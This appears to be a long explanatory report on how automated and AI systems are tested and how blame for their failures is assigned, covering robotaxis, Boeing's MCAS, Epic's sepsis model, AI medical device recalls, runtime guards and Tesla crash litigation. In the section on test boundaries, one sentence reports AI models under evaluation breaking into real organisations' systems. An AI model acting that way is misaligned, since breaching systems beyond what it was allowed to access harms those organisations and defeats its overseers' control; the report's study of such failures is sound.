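Mileage on public roads comes from real driving, but most tests before release use recorded data, closed courses or simulators. Their results hold only if the test conditions resemble those in which the system will be used. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that estimating a failure rate from tests requires testers to draw cases at random from the situations the system will meet in use, reproduce the surroundings accurately, and judge correctly whether the system passed each one.

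A small mismatch between test conditions and real use can make the estimated failure rate far too low. Suppose a car fails on one trip in 100,000 on clear roads and one in 100 on snow. A company that tests only on clear roads will estimate one failure in 100,000 trips. If 2 per cent of customers' trips are on snow, the real rate is about one in 4,800, or 21 times the estimate.

Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy, argue that a data set is always a limited picture of the world, so performance in real use is "necessarily lower" than in tests. This is usually true, but not necessarily, since testers can deliberately choose cases that are harder than everyday use. More importantly, they point out that engineers test ordinary software against a written description of what it should do,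 whereas a trained model has no such description and the training data serve as a substitute. If the test data come from the same collection, whatever is missing from the training data will probably be missing from the test too.

The many kinds of rare situations make this worse. If there are 1,000 different hazards and a car meets each one once in 100 million miles on average, a test fleet that drives 10 million miles will meet about 95 of them. Even if engineers fix all 95 perfectly, the car will still meet one of the other 905 about every 110,000 miles, compared with one hazard every 100,000 miles before. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that real driving is like this, with difficult cases that do not "thin out" as engineers deal with them.

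Waymo's results suggest that the problem is manageable on city streets, at least as measured by injuries. But the problem explains why a robotaxi can drive for years and then encounter something no tester had thought of, such as another car throwing a pedestrian into its path.

Tests can also make a foreseeable failure look easier to handle than it is. When Boeing assessed MCAS, an automated flight-control system on the 737 MAX, it had pilots in a simulator respond to MCAS pushing the nose down when it should not. According to a 2019 review by the NTSB, Boeing did not simulate the false reading from the angle-of-attack vane that could cause this. In the accidents, the false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to work out what was wrong amid several alarms that the simulator pilots had not faced.

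A product's long record can make such shortcuts seem harmless. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) uses NASA's nine-step technology readiness scale. The 737 had been flying for more than 50 years and clearly belonged on the top step, but Cummings puts the MAX's new control software at only five or six. People assumed the software needed no special treatment because the aircraft was so well proven. The same applies to a car company that adds partial automation to a popular model.

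Cummings also warns against treating demonstrations as tests. A company chooses the route, weather and time of day for a demonstration, and it usually picks conditions in which it expects the system to succeed. A useful test has to include conditions in which the system might fail.

### Simulators and separate parts

Engineers need simulators to rehearse dangerous situations thousands of times without endangering anyone, but a simulator contains only what somebody put into it. If Cruise's engineers had built a simulated bus on the same wrong assumption about how articulated buses move, their software would have predicted its movements perfectly, and the test would have missed the error.

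Some simulations also skip perception. They give the planning software a list of objects with exact positions instead of camera images, so they can't show when the camera would have missed one. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash had a similar limitation, so Thatcham's physical test was a valuable check on it. Companies can reduce the risk that the simulator and the driving software share the same mistakes by comparing simulated drives with recorded ones and by having different people build the two.

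Testing parts separately can also miss problems, as the example of the invented car with the 47-metre stopping distance showed. Koopman and Widen find a similar weakness in how the car industry treats hazards. Under ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, engineers usually analyse hazards one by one and reduce the risk from each to an acceptable level, but the standard does not require them to add up the remaining risks.

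The total risk can be unacceptable even if the risk from each hazard is acceptable. If a car has 500 hazards and each kills one person per 10 billion miles, together they kill five people per 100 million miles, more than four times the rate for human drivers. UL 4600, a newer standard for automated vehicles, recommends adding up the risks. This is an improvement, but it can't account for hazards that arise only when two parts interact, which require tests of the whole vehicle.

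Koopman and Widen also point out that testing a car within its operating conditions is not enough if no driver is there to keep it within them. One robotaxi, for example, drove through a construction site and got stuck in wet concrete. Testers therefore need to check what the car does when it reaches the edge of those conditions, or when a sudden change in the weather puts it outside them.

### The Epic sepsis model

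The sepsis alert that Michigan's hospital switched off in 2020 is the best-known medical example of the gap between a developer's tests and real use. Epic developed the model behind it from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. Few outsiders had checked it because Epic kept the model's details confidential.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the first large independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, in 2021. They compared the scores the model had calculated during 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 with the patients' records. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, about 7 per cent.

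A common measure of such a model is the chance that it scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not. Guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

If the hospital had used a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, to trigger an alert, the model would have flagged 18 per cent of all stays and still missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. Only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already recognised many of the sepsis cases that the model flagged. It flagged only 183 patients, 7 per cent of all those with sepsis, who had not received timely antibiotics.

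All these patients came before the pandemic, so Covid-19 can't explain the result. Part of the difference from Epic's figures probably arose because each side defined sepsis and its onset differently. Doctors' orders for antibiotics also influenced the score, so the model could seem to predict a case that a doctor already suspected. A test can count such a prediction as a success even though it is of no use on the ward.

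Epic disputed the findings and said hospitals needed to adjust the model to their own patients. But in October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders and recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use.

The study covered one hospital and did not measure whether the model had harmed anyone. A missed alert is also less dangerous if doctors and nurses keep looking for sepsis themselves. But the study showed that hundreds of hospitals were using a model whose performance they had mostly taken on trust, even though a hospital could test it with records it already had.

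### Recalls of medical devices

Many medical devices with AI components reach American hospitals without a trial on patients. The FDA usually clears such a device if the manufacturer shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Manufacturers can often show this with recorded data or laboratory tests.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a study in JAMA Health Forum, examined the 950 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had issued 182 recalls, covering 60 of the devices. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were concentrated among devices whose manufacturers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or their data.

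Better testing could plausibly have prevented some of these recalls, especially the early ones, because a trial might have caught faults that hospitals found within months. But the study shows only an association. Most of the recalls involved large, publicly traded companies, whose devices may be more widely used, giving hospitals more chances to discover faults. Clinical validation would also miss some problems, such as software that fails when it loses its network connection.

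Manufacturers often recall a device before it has hurt anyone, and a company that looks hard for faults may issue more recalls than a careless one. Recall figures are therefore better evidence that tests before authorisation miss faults than that the faults harmed patients.

### What Bloomfield and Rushby would add to testing

Aircraft makers need even stronger evidence of safety than car companies, and they get it without relying on testing alone. An airliner is usually required to have no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this only by testing would take a single aircraft about 115,000 years of continuous flight. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for n hours without a failure, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another n hours without one is only about even.

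Aviation engineers also have evidence from examining the design in detail and checking the software against its specification. If this makes them 95 per cent confident that the system has no faults, then after n hours without a failure they can reasonably expect about 10n more. They can start with a few aircraft, which need only modest testing, and use each year's experience to justify more flying the next year.

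Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this approach does not work for AI components, because nobody understands a trained model with millions of adjustable numbers well enough to be 95 per cent confident that it has no faults. That leaves testing as the only evidence, and testing alone is not enough. They conclude that engineers should trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, called guards, that check its behaviour while it runs.

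This works well where a conventional guard can measure the hazard. For example, a drone may be safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. Ordinary navigation software can check the drone's position and take over if it is about to leave, however badly the AI component behaves. The engineers then have to prove only that the navigation software is safe.

A car is much harder to guard because the system that checks its path has to locate pedestrians. If that system uses the same perception model as the car, it will miss the same people. If it uses only simple radar and emergency braking, it can handle obstacles straight ahead but not a car coming from the side.

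Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose several layers, as in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the reactor, another keeps it within safe limits and a third shuts it down. In a car, the main AI component would do the driving. A second AI component, with different training and perhaps different sensors, would watch for danger and intervene gently. Conventional emergency braking would be the last resort. The car would also record minor warning signs, such as passing within a metre of a pedestrian, so that engineers could find a weakness before it caused an accident.

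These safeguards can also create hazards. Suppose the main system recognises an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake detects only an obstacle and stops the car abruptly, perhaps in front of a lorry. The second layer might prevent this by changing lanes early, but it also adds software that can itself fail or conflict with the rest of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards may cause false alarms and crude interventions, and that nobody can prove that two AI components will fail independently.

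In the BlueCruise crashes, neither Ford braked for the stationary car ahead, which suggests that the last layer is also less dependable than the proposal requires. Engineers need to show that a guard works before they can count it as a solution.

Researchers also disagree about how much proof of safety to demand. Bloomfield and Rushby think that the public may expect self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Kalra worries that if standards are too strict, the cars may never reach the roads in the numbers needed to test them. Human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, so delaying a system that is five times safer would mean more deaths. Waymo's record strengthens Kalra's argument in the case of robotaxis on city streets. It is little help in judging a new system that has no such record, and Bloomfield and Rushby are right that a good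 test result is not enough evidence to rely on for such a system.

### When the test does the harm

Developers test a system because they don't yet know whether it is safe, so they must assume it will sometimes fail. A well-designed test limits the damage by some means other than the system itself. Nobody was hurt when Amazon's drones crashed at Pendleton and Aurora's prototype crashed at Manassas, because both companies were flying uncrewed aircraft over closed ground. At Tempe, the only protection was one operator, who was looking at her phone.

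Even conscientious operators make poor safeguards. If a prototype would cause a serious crash every 10,000 miles without intervention, and its operator prevents 99 out of 100 of those crashes, the test fleet will have one serious crash per million miles. That is about five times the rate in Waymo's figures for human drivers. To match human drivers, the operator would have to prevent about 998 out of 1,000.

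A prototype can also surprise other people on the road. Cummings describes a driverless shuttle that met an articulated lorry reversing slowly. The lorry's driver expected the shuttle to back out of the way, as a human driver would have. The shuttle stopped but could not reverse, and the lorry hit it. The collision happened in Las Vegas in November 2017, on the shuttle's first day of carrying the public, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB found that the attendant on board was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency.

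Software tests can also affect systems outside the test. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that AI models under evaluation had broken into real organisations' systems. In Anthropic's case, this happened because the evaluations were misconfigured.

Boundaries also matter because the people outside them have not agreed to take part in the test. Unlike a test pilot, who knows and accepts the risks, Elaine Herzberg had no say in Uber's programme. Koopman and Widen add that the risk may fall unevenly. Eleven of the 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported were in or near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district, and companies kept testing there. The district's unusually large number of emergency calls probably explains much of the concentration, but it is also a reason to test there later and more cautiously.

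### Where a test ends and normal operation begins

A company's name for an activity is a poor guide to whether it is a test. Uber called its driving in Tempe a test, although its car travelled at the speed limit among ordinary traffic. Waymo is still using its robotaxis to learn whether its latest software is safe, even though they carry paying passengers.

Testing is better distinguished from normal operation by what people rely on for safety. In normal operation they rely on the system itself, and the company should already have evidence that it is safe enough. During a test that evidence is incomplete, so safety has to come from outside the system, for example from a fence, a low speed limit or a second operator. The company should also decide in advance which results will make it stop the test. If it removes the outside protection before it has the evidence, it has started normal operation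 too early, even if it still calls it a test.

By this standard, Uber had moved too far towards normal operation when it took the second operator out of its cars. The standard also applies to software updates. When a robotaxi company sends new software to cars with nobody in the driving seat, it removes the outside protection and relies partly on evidence from the previous version.

The change from testing to normal operation is usually gradual, and a company can make it safer by expanding in steps, each no larger than the evidence so far justifies. Koopman objects that this exposes the earliest users to the most risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it does, but consider it ethical if there is already good reason to think that the initial risk is tolerable. Their condition is reasonable for passengers, who can wait for a later version, but it needs to be stricter for pedestrians and other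 drivers, who have no choice about sharing the road with the first one.

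## How the four causes differ from operator error

An operator's mistake and an engineer's mistake can contribute to the same crash, but they occur at different times and need different remedies. The table compares operator error with the four causes that precede it.

| Cause | When it arises | Who can see it before the accident | Does it repeat across a fleet? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
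| Operator error | During use, usually seconds or minutes before the harm | The operator, a passenger or a monitoring camera | Only if something leads many operators to make the same mistake | Training, rest, discipline, or a design that tolerates the mistake |
| Organisational oversight | Often months or years earlier | Managers, auditors and regulators | Yes, in everything the organisation runs or approves | New requirements, and people with the power to enforce them |
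| Design | Before the system goes into use | Engineers, but rarely the operator | Yes, in every copy that meets the same conditions | A redesign, often sent out as an update |
| Maintenance | After the system goes into use | Technicians, and engineers who monitor the system | A misaligned sensor affects one machine, but a faulty update can affect all of them | Repair, recalibration, retraining or a return to earlier software |
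| Testing | Before release, or during a trial | Testers and whoever reviews their plans | A missed fault reaches every copy, while a dangerous trial threatens the people nearby | Tests closer to real use, and protection from outside the system |

Operators can correct their own mistakes if they notice them in time, but they can't correct a weakness in the system that nobody has told them about. For example, a driver who had read all of Ford's manual could not have known that, above 65 mph, the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles.

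### A hundred thousand lapses and one software fault

In this invented example, 100,000 people drive the same model of car. Each driver crashes because of a lapse of attention about once in 1,000 years of driving, so the fleet has about 100 such crashes a year, or about two a week. If the lapses are independent, the crashes happen in different places and for different reasons, and three or more would happen on the same day only about once a year.

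Now suppose that the drivers never lapse, but the cars' software can't detect stationary vehicles in dense fog, so each car driving in it has a 1 in 100 chance of crashing. All 100,000 cars have the fault, but it has no effect on most days. One morning, fog covers a region where 10,000 of the cars are on the road, and about 100 of them crash. If this happens once a year, the annual total is the same as for the lapses. But the region's hospitals receive all the injured at once, and the company may have sold the cars for months without any sign of danger.

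The remedies differ just as much. Retraining the 100 drivers who crashed would barely change the next year's total, because the other 99,900 are just as likely to have a lapse. But correcting the software once could protect every car before the next fog.

Lapses are not always independent, however. If a new feature makes every driver twice as likely to stop paying attention, the fleet will have about 200 crashes a year instead of 100, and each will still look like one person's mistake. An investigator could not detect the change from a single crash but could detect it from yearly totals, because chance alone rarely moves a total of 100 by more than about 20. In a fleet of only 1,000 cars, the expected total would rise from one crash to two, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

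### Three tests for a disputed case

When a company blames the operator and its critics blame the machine, three questions help to settle the dispute:

1. Would another competent operator, with the same training and information, probably have done the same?
2. Could this operator have prevented the harm in the time available?
3. Does the pattern recur with other operators?

Investigators can use what safety specialists call the substitution test, which is to consider whether another competent person would have made the same mistake. If so, replacing the operator would not remove the danger. To avoid hindsight bias, investigators have to judge this by what the operator knew at the time. They can also put other operators in a simulator, as long as they reproduce the alarms and confusion of the real event and don't reveal what is coming.

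To judge whether the operator had enough time, investigators compare the interval between the first sign of danger and the last moment for effective action with the time a person needs to notice, decide and act. They should do this for an attentive operator and again for one in the state that the system tends to produce. In San Antonio, an attentive driver could see the stopped Honda for about 12 seconds, but BlueCruise had let its driver get by with glances at the road that each lasted only a fraction of a second.

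To find out whether other people make the same mistake, investigators need records of other crashes and near misses, along with the distance driven. These records are often missing, as the gaps in NHTSA's crash data show. A lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that only one person makes the mistake.

Operator error and design can both contribute to the same accident. A driver may have had plenty of time to brake but behaved as many other people do in the same car. A company that deals only with the driver in such a case should expect another crash.

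### The Tesla that hit a house in Katy

At about 8:03 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, where it needed to turn right. It went straight on and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, aged 76. The driver had minor injuries. The weather was clear, the road was dry and it was still light.

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), puts the car's speed at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but data from the car indicated that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI, wrote on social media that the car had reached 73 mph and that the driver still had his foot on the pedal after the crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The NTSB report supports his account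 of the override but does not mention the pedal's position after the crash.

On the evidence so far, the tests suggest driver error. A competent person would not knowingly accelerate to 70 mph towards the end of a residential street. The driver probably also had time to stop. If the car was travelling at 30 mph when he pressed the pedal and it accelerated at 5 metres per second squared, it took nearly four seconds to reach 73 mph. An alert driver can notice such strong acceleration and lift their foot off the pedal in less time.

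There is no good evidence yet on whether the pattern recurs. The Associated Press reported that NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations in the past decade into crashes involving Tesla's self-driving or driver-assistance technology, including this one. But those investigations cover many kinds of crash, so the total doesn't show that other drivers have pressed the accelerator to the floor.

The biggest gap in the public account is why the driver pressed the accelerator. According to the police report, he was not drunk and was cooperating. He may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, become ill, or reacted to something the software did. The answers depend on which explanation is correct. For example, competent drivers occasionally press the wrong pedal, and engineers can design a car to limit its power when someone floors the accelerator with a wall ahead. If he had become ill, the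 four seconds would not have helped him.

Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the NTSB published its preliminary report, according to Covering Katy, a local news site. The Associated Press inferred from that report that the software was not to blame, but the NTSB had not determined a probable cause and wrote that all aspects of the crash were still under investigation.

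### The TuSimple lorry

In April 2022 a lorry belonging to TuSimple, a company developing self-driving lorries, suddenly veered off course and hit a concrete barrier. That August the Wall Street Journal reported that, according to an internal TuSimple document, nobody had properly rebooted the driving system before engaging it, so the system carried out an outdated command. TuSimple publicly blamed human error. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that this was misleading, because the system itself had turned the wheel and common safeguards would have prevented the crash. In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings also blames faulty software.

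The tests give a very different result here than they do for Katy. Competent people who repeat a procedure hundreds of times will sometimes skip a step, so another operator could well have made the same mistake. Once the lorry swerved, there was probably very little time to act. For example, a lorry that turns 5 degrees off course at 65 mph moves sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, so it reaches a barrier 3 metres away in 1.2 seconds. A person who needs 1.5 seconds to react would be too late to prevent the collision.

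Any lorry with the same software could have executed an old command if its crew had skipped the reboot, though it is unclear whether other TuSimple crews had done so. The missed reboot was a mistake, so TuSimple's explanation was incomplete rather than false. Changing the design is the more reliable remedy, because software can discard outdated commands and stay disengaged until the reboot is complete. If the company had only reminded its operators, one forgotten reboot could have caused another crash.

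### What the 94 per cent figure measures

NHTSA described the driver's error as "the last event in the crash causal chain" and added that this was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". Cummings points out in IEEE Spectrum that this caveat appears in the report that supporters of self-driving cars often cite when they claim that human error causes 94 per cent of crashes.

Investigators had chosen only one critical reason for each crash, which hides any other causes. Suppose a driver's mistake was the last thing to go wrong in 94 out of 100 crashes, but 40 of those 94 also happened on badly lit roads and 30 at confusing junctions. If investigators count only the last event, they assign 94 crashes to drivers and at most six to everything else. If they count every contributing factor, they get 94 for drivers, 40 for lighting and 30 for junctions. The total exceeds 100 because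 many crashes have several causes. Better lighting might have prevented some of the crashes that investigators assign entirely to drivers when they use the first method.

The Tempe and San Antonio crashes would count as human error under this method, since in each case the person in the driver's seat failed to brake. The figure would leave out the software that lost track of Elaine Herzberg and the monitoring that accepted a glance of 0.2 seconds.

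Driverless cars also wouldn't necessarily avoid 94 per cent of crashes. They would avoid drunkenness and distraction, but their engineers can make new mistakes, and somebody else can still hit them. Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes is much better evidence of what automation can achieve, because it comes from counting robotaxis' actual crashes.

### The moral crumple zone

People who look only at the last event before an accident usually blame whoever was at the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, and this protects the technological system and its makers. This can happen by accident or on purpose.

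Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, which involved fixed-rule automation. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as it should have, but a relief valve opened and jammed, so cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left their valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

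The operators then made the accident worse. They had no instrument that directly showed the level of cooling water, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed the accident mainly on human error. But managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and designers had built the control room that misled the operators.

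Other operators had already made the mistake that the Three Mile Island crew made. In September 1977, a similar valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there also cut off emergency cooling water too soon. That reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. When two crews misread the same situation in the same way, the instruments and training need attention as well as the crews.

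Elish argues that the operators were blamed out of proportion to their control, not that they did nothing wrong, and the evidence from Three Mile Island supports her. But she relies heavily on press coverage of a few famous accidents, which can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. Expert inquiries may also correct the first headlines. Even at Three Mile Island, she acknowledges, the presidential commission that stressed "human failures" also described the underlying problems as systemic.

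The Tempe crash, which she uses to introduce her article, is a mixed case. The operator could have prevented the crash by watching the road, so she was more than a convenient person to blame, and the NTSB ranked her inattention above Uber's failings. But Uber had created many of the conditions for the crash, and prosecutors still decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

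### Where to stop tracing causes

Looking further back carries the opposite danger, because every cause has an earlier one. The Tempe operator's supervisors rarely checked her, their managers had no safety division, and the executives above them were competing with other companies for investors' money. If an earlier cause excuses a later one, each person in this chain can blame the person above, and nobody is responsible.

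Attributing operators' errors to the system could excuse negligence. A driver who reads messages at 70 mph could blame the monitoring system for allowing it. If Uber had treated every breach of its phone ban as a failure of the system, its operators might have concluded that the ban didn't matter. Operators' choices still affect safety, and the prospect of punishment probably makes some operators more careful.

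The objection justifies limiting how far back investigators go, but not stopping at the operator. Investigators can ask, as with the Tempe findings, whether the accident would probably have happened without a given decision. The evidence that an earlier decision mattered usually weakens as they go further back. At Tempe it was strong for the disabled Volvo braking system and uncertain for Arizona's rules, and it would be weaker still for the investors. Investigators can also stop when they reach people who had neither the information nor the authority to act differently.

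Blaming a manufacturer also doesn't require blaming the driver less. The drunk driver in Philadelphia did something seriously wrong whether or not Ford should have limited the car's speed. A prosecutor can deal with her conduct while engineers change the software. But courts that award compensation must divide a fixed sum, which can make their findings look like a measurement of causes.

### The Key Largo crash

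The clearest example is *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a crash near Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. The best pretrial account of the facts is the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). In it, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims could go to a jury.

George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on this kind of road, but he used the accelerator to reach 62 mph. The car kept steering, and a visual alert warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the pedal. About a minute later he dropped his phone and reached down for it as the car approached a T-junction.

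The Tesla detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact. The car ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was badly injured.

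McGee could easily have prevented the crash. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), a distance the car covered in 11 seconds. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, he would have needed about 97 metres to stop. Most competent drivers would not search the floor for a phone at that speed. Drivers also get distracted in this way without automation, and others had run the same stop sign in cars without Autopilot.

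But McGee's behaviour followed a pattern that Tesla had recorded. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts", which suspended Autopilot after he repeatedly ignored warnings to pay attention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

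Tesla also stated in its manual that Autopilot's steering function was intended only for motorways and similar roads, but let drivers use it on two-lane country roads such as this one. McGee knew that he was responsible for driving, but testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

The plaintiffs argued that the design was defective because Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, its monitoring of drivers was too weak, and its emergency braking did not respond to a vehicle parked outside the lane. Cummings was one of their experts, so her criticism of Tesla elsewhere is not disinterested. She conceded that she could not know whether McGee would have reached for his phone without Autopilot.

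The claim survived despite that uncertainty. Under Florida law, the plaintiffs had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injuries. Bloom noted that an injury can have several legal causes and that none has to be the main one. She found enough evidence for a jury to decide that both McGee and Tesla had contributed substantially.

### How the jury divided responsibility

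In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Tesla has to pay only its own share of the compensation, but it owes all of the punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

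The table combines figures from Mint's *Blow to Elon Musk as US court refuses to scrap $243 million*, Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* and Tesla's court filings.

| | Total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the death of Benavides Leon | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
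| All damages | $329 million | About $243 million |

The percentages represent the jury's judgment of how much responsibility each party should bear, which is partly a moral question. They do not measure how much each failure caused the crash. McGee would have prevented the crash if he had been paying attention. If a ban on using Autopilot on that road would have kept him attentive, as the plaintiffs argued, then avoiding either failure would have prevented the crash, and no experiment could show that one was twice as important as the other.

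The jury's list was also much shorter than an investigator's would be. Its two shares add up to 100 per cent, so it assigned no fault to the regulator that set no standard for driver monitoring, or to the authority responsible for a dark road ending at a junction where other drivers had crashed. The NTSB can include such bodies among the contributing factors because its purpose is to prevent future accidents, and it doesn't have to decide who pays damages.

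The result also depends on who sues. Marquette University Law School explains that in most states, a driver who was 67 per cent responsible for his own injuries would have received nothing from Tesla, even if the design and the crash were identical. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had done nothing to cause the crash. Marquette's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury did not hold Tesla responsible. A manufacturer's record in court is therefore a poor guide to whether its design contributes to crashes.

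### The appeal

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. McGee was pressing the accelerator, and Tesla argued that a car should not stop when its driver is doing that. The company also said the plaintiffs had turned the jury against it with evidence about Elon Musk's statements, other accidents and its handling of crash data.

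Tesla's argument is strongest on emergency braking, since its filing cites tests in which none of the most advanced cars of 2019 could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. It is weaker on the other two alleged defects. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling Super Cruise, which worked only on mapped motorways and watched the driver's face with a camera. Both safeguards were therefore technically possible, although neither would necessarily have changed McGee's behaviour.

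Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Bloom rejected the request in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group supporting Tesla, points out that the trial was about strict liability, which requires a defective product but no proof of careless or malicious conduct. Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or for negligence comparable to criminal manslaughter. The foundation argues that Tesla's compliance with industry standards and efforts to reduce misuse rule out both. In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla in another Autopilot case, with facts the foundation considers very similar.

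Even if the appeals court allows punitive damages, it may reduce them. Tesla argues that Florida law caps them at three times the company's share of the compensation, or about $128 million, and that the US Constitution limits them to no more than that share, about $43 million. Tesla also wants the total compensation cut to $69 million, of which it would pay about $23 million. Depending on which arguments succeed, it could owe between nothing and the full $243 million.

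Tesla and its supporters also warn that such verdicts will discourage companies from introducing safety features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page describes a brief opposing any duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The warning should be taken seriously for emergency braking, which has a good record of reducing crashes. It is less persuasive for partial automation, because the IIHS found no such benefit in the cars it studied. Restricting partial automation to suitable roads would hurt a manufacturer's sales more than the safety of its cars.

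The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot's defects led to the crash and that Tesla had misled McGee about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).
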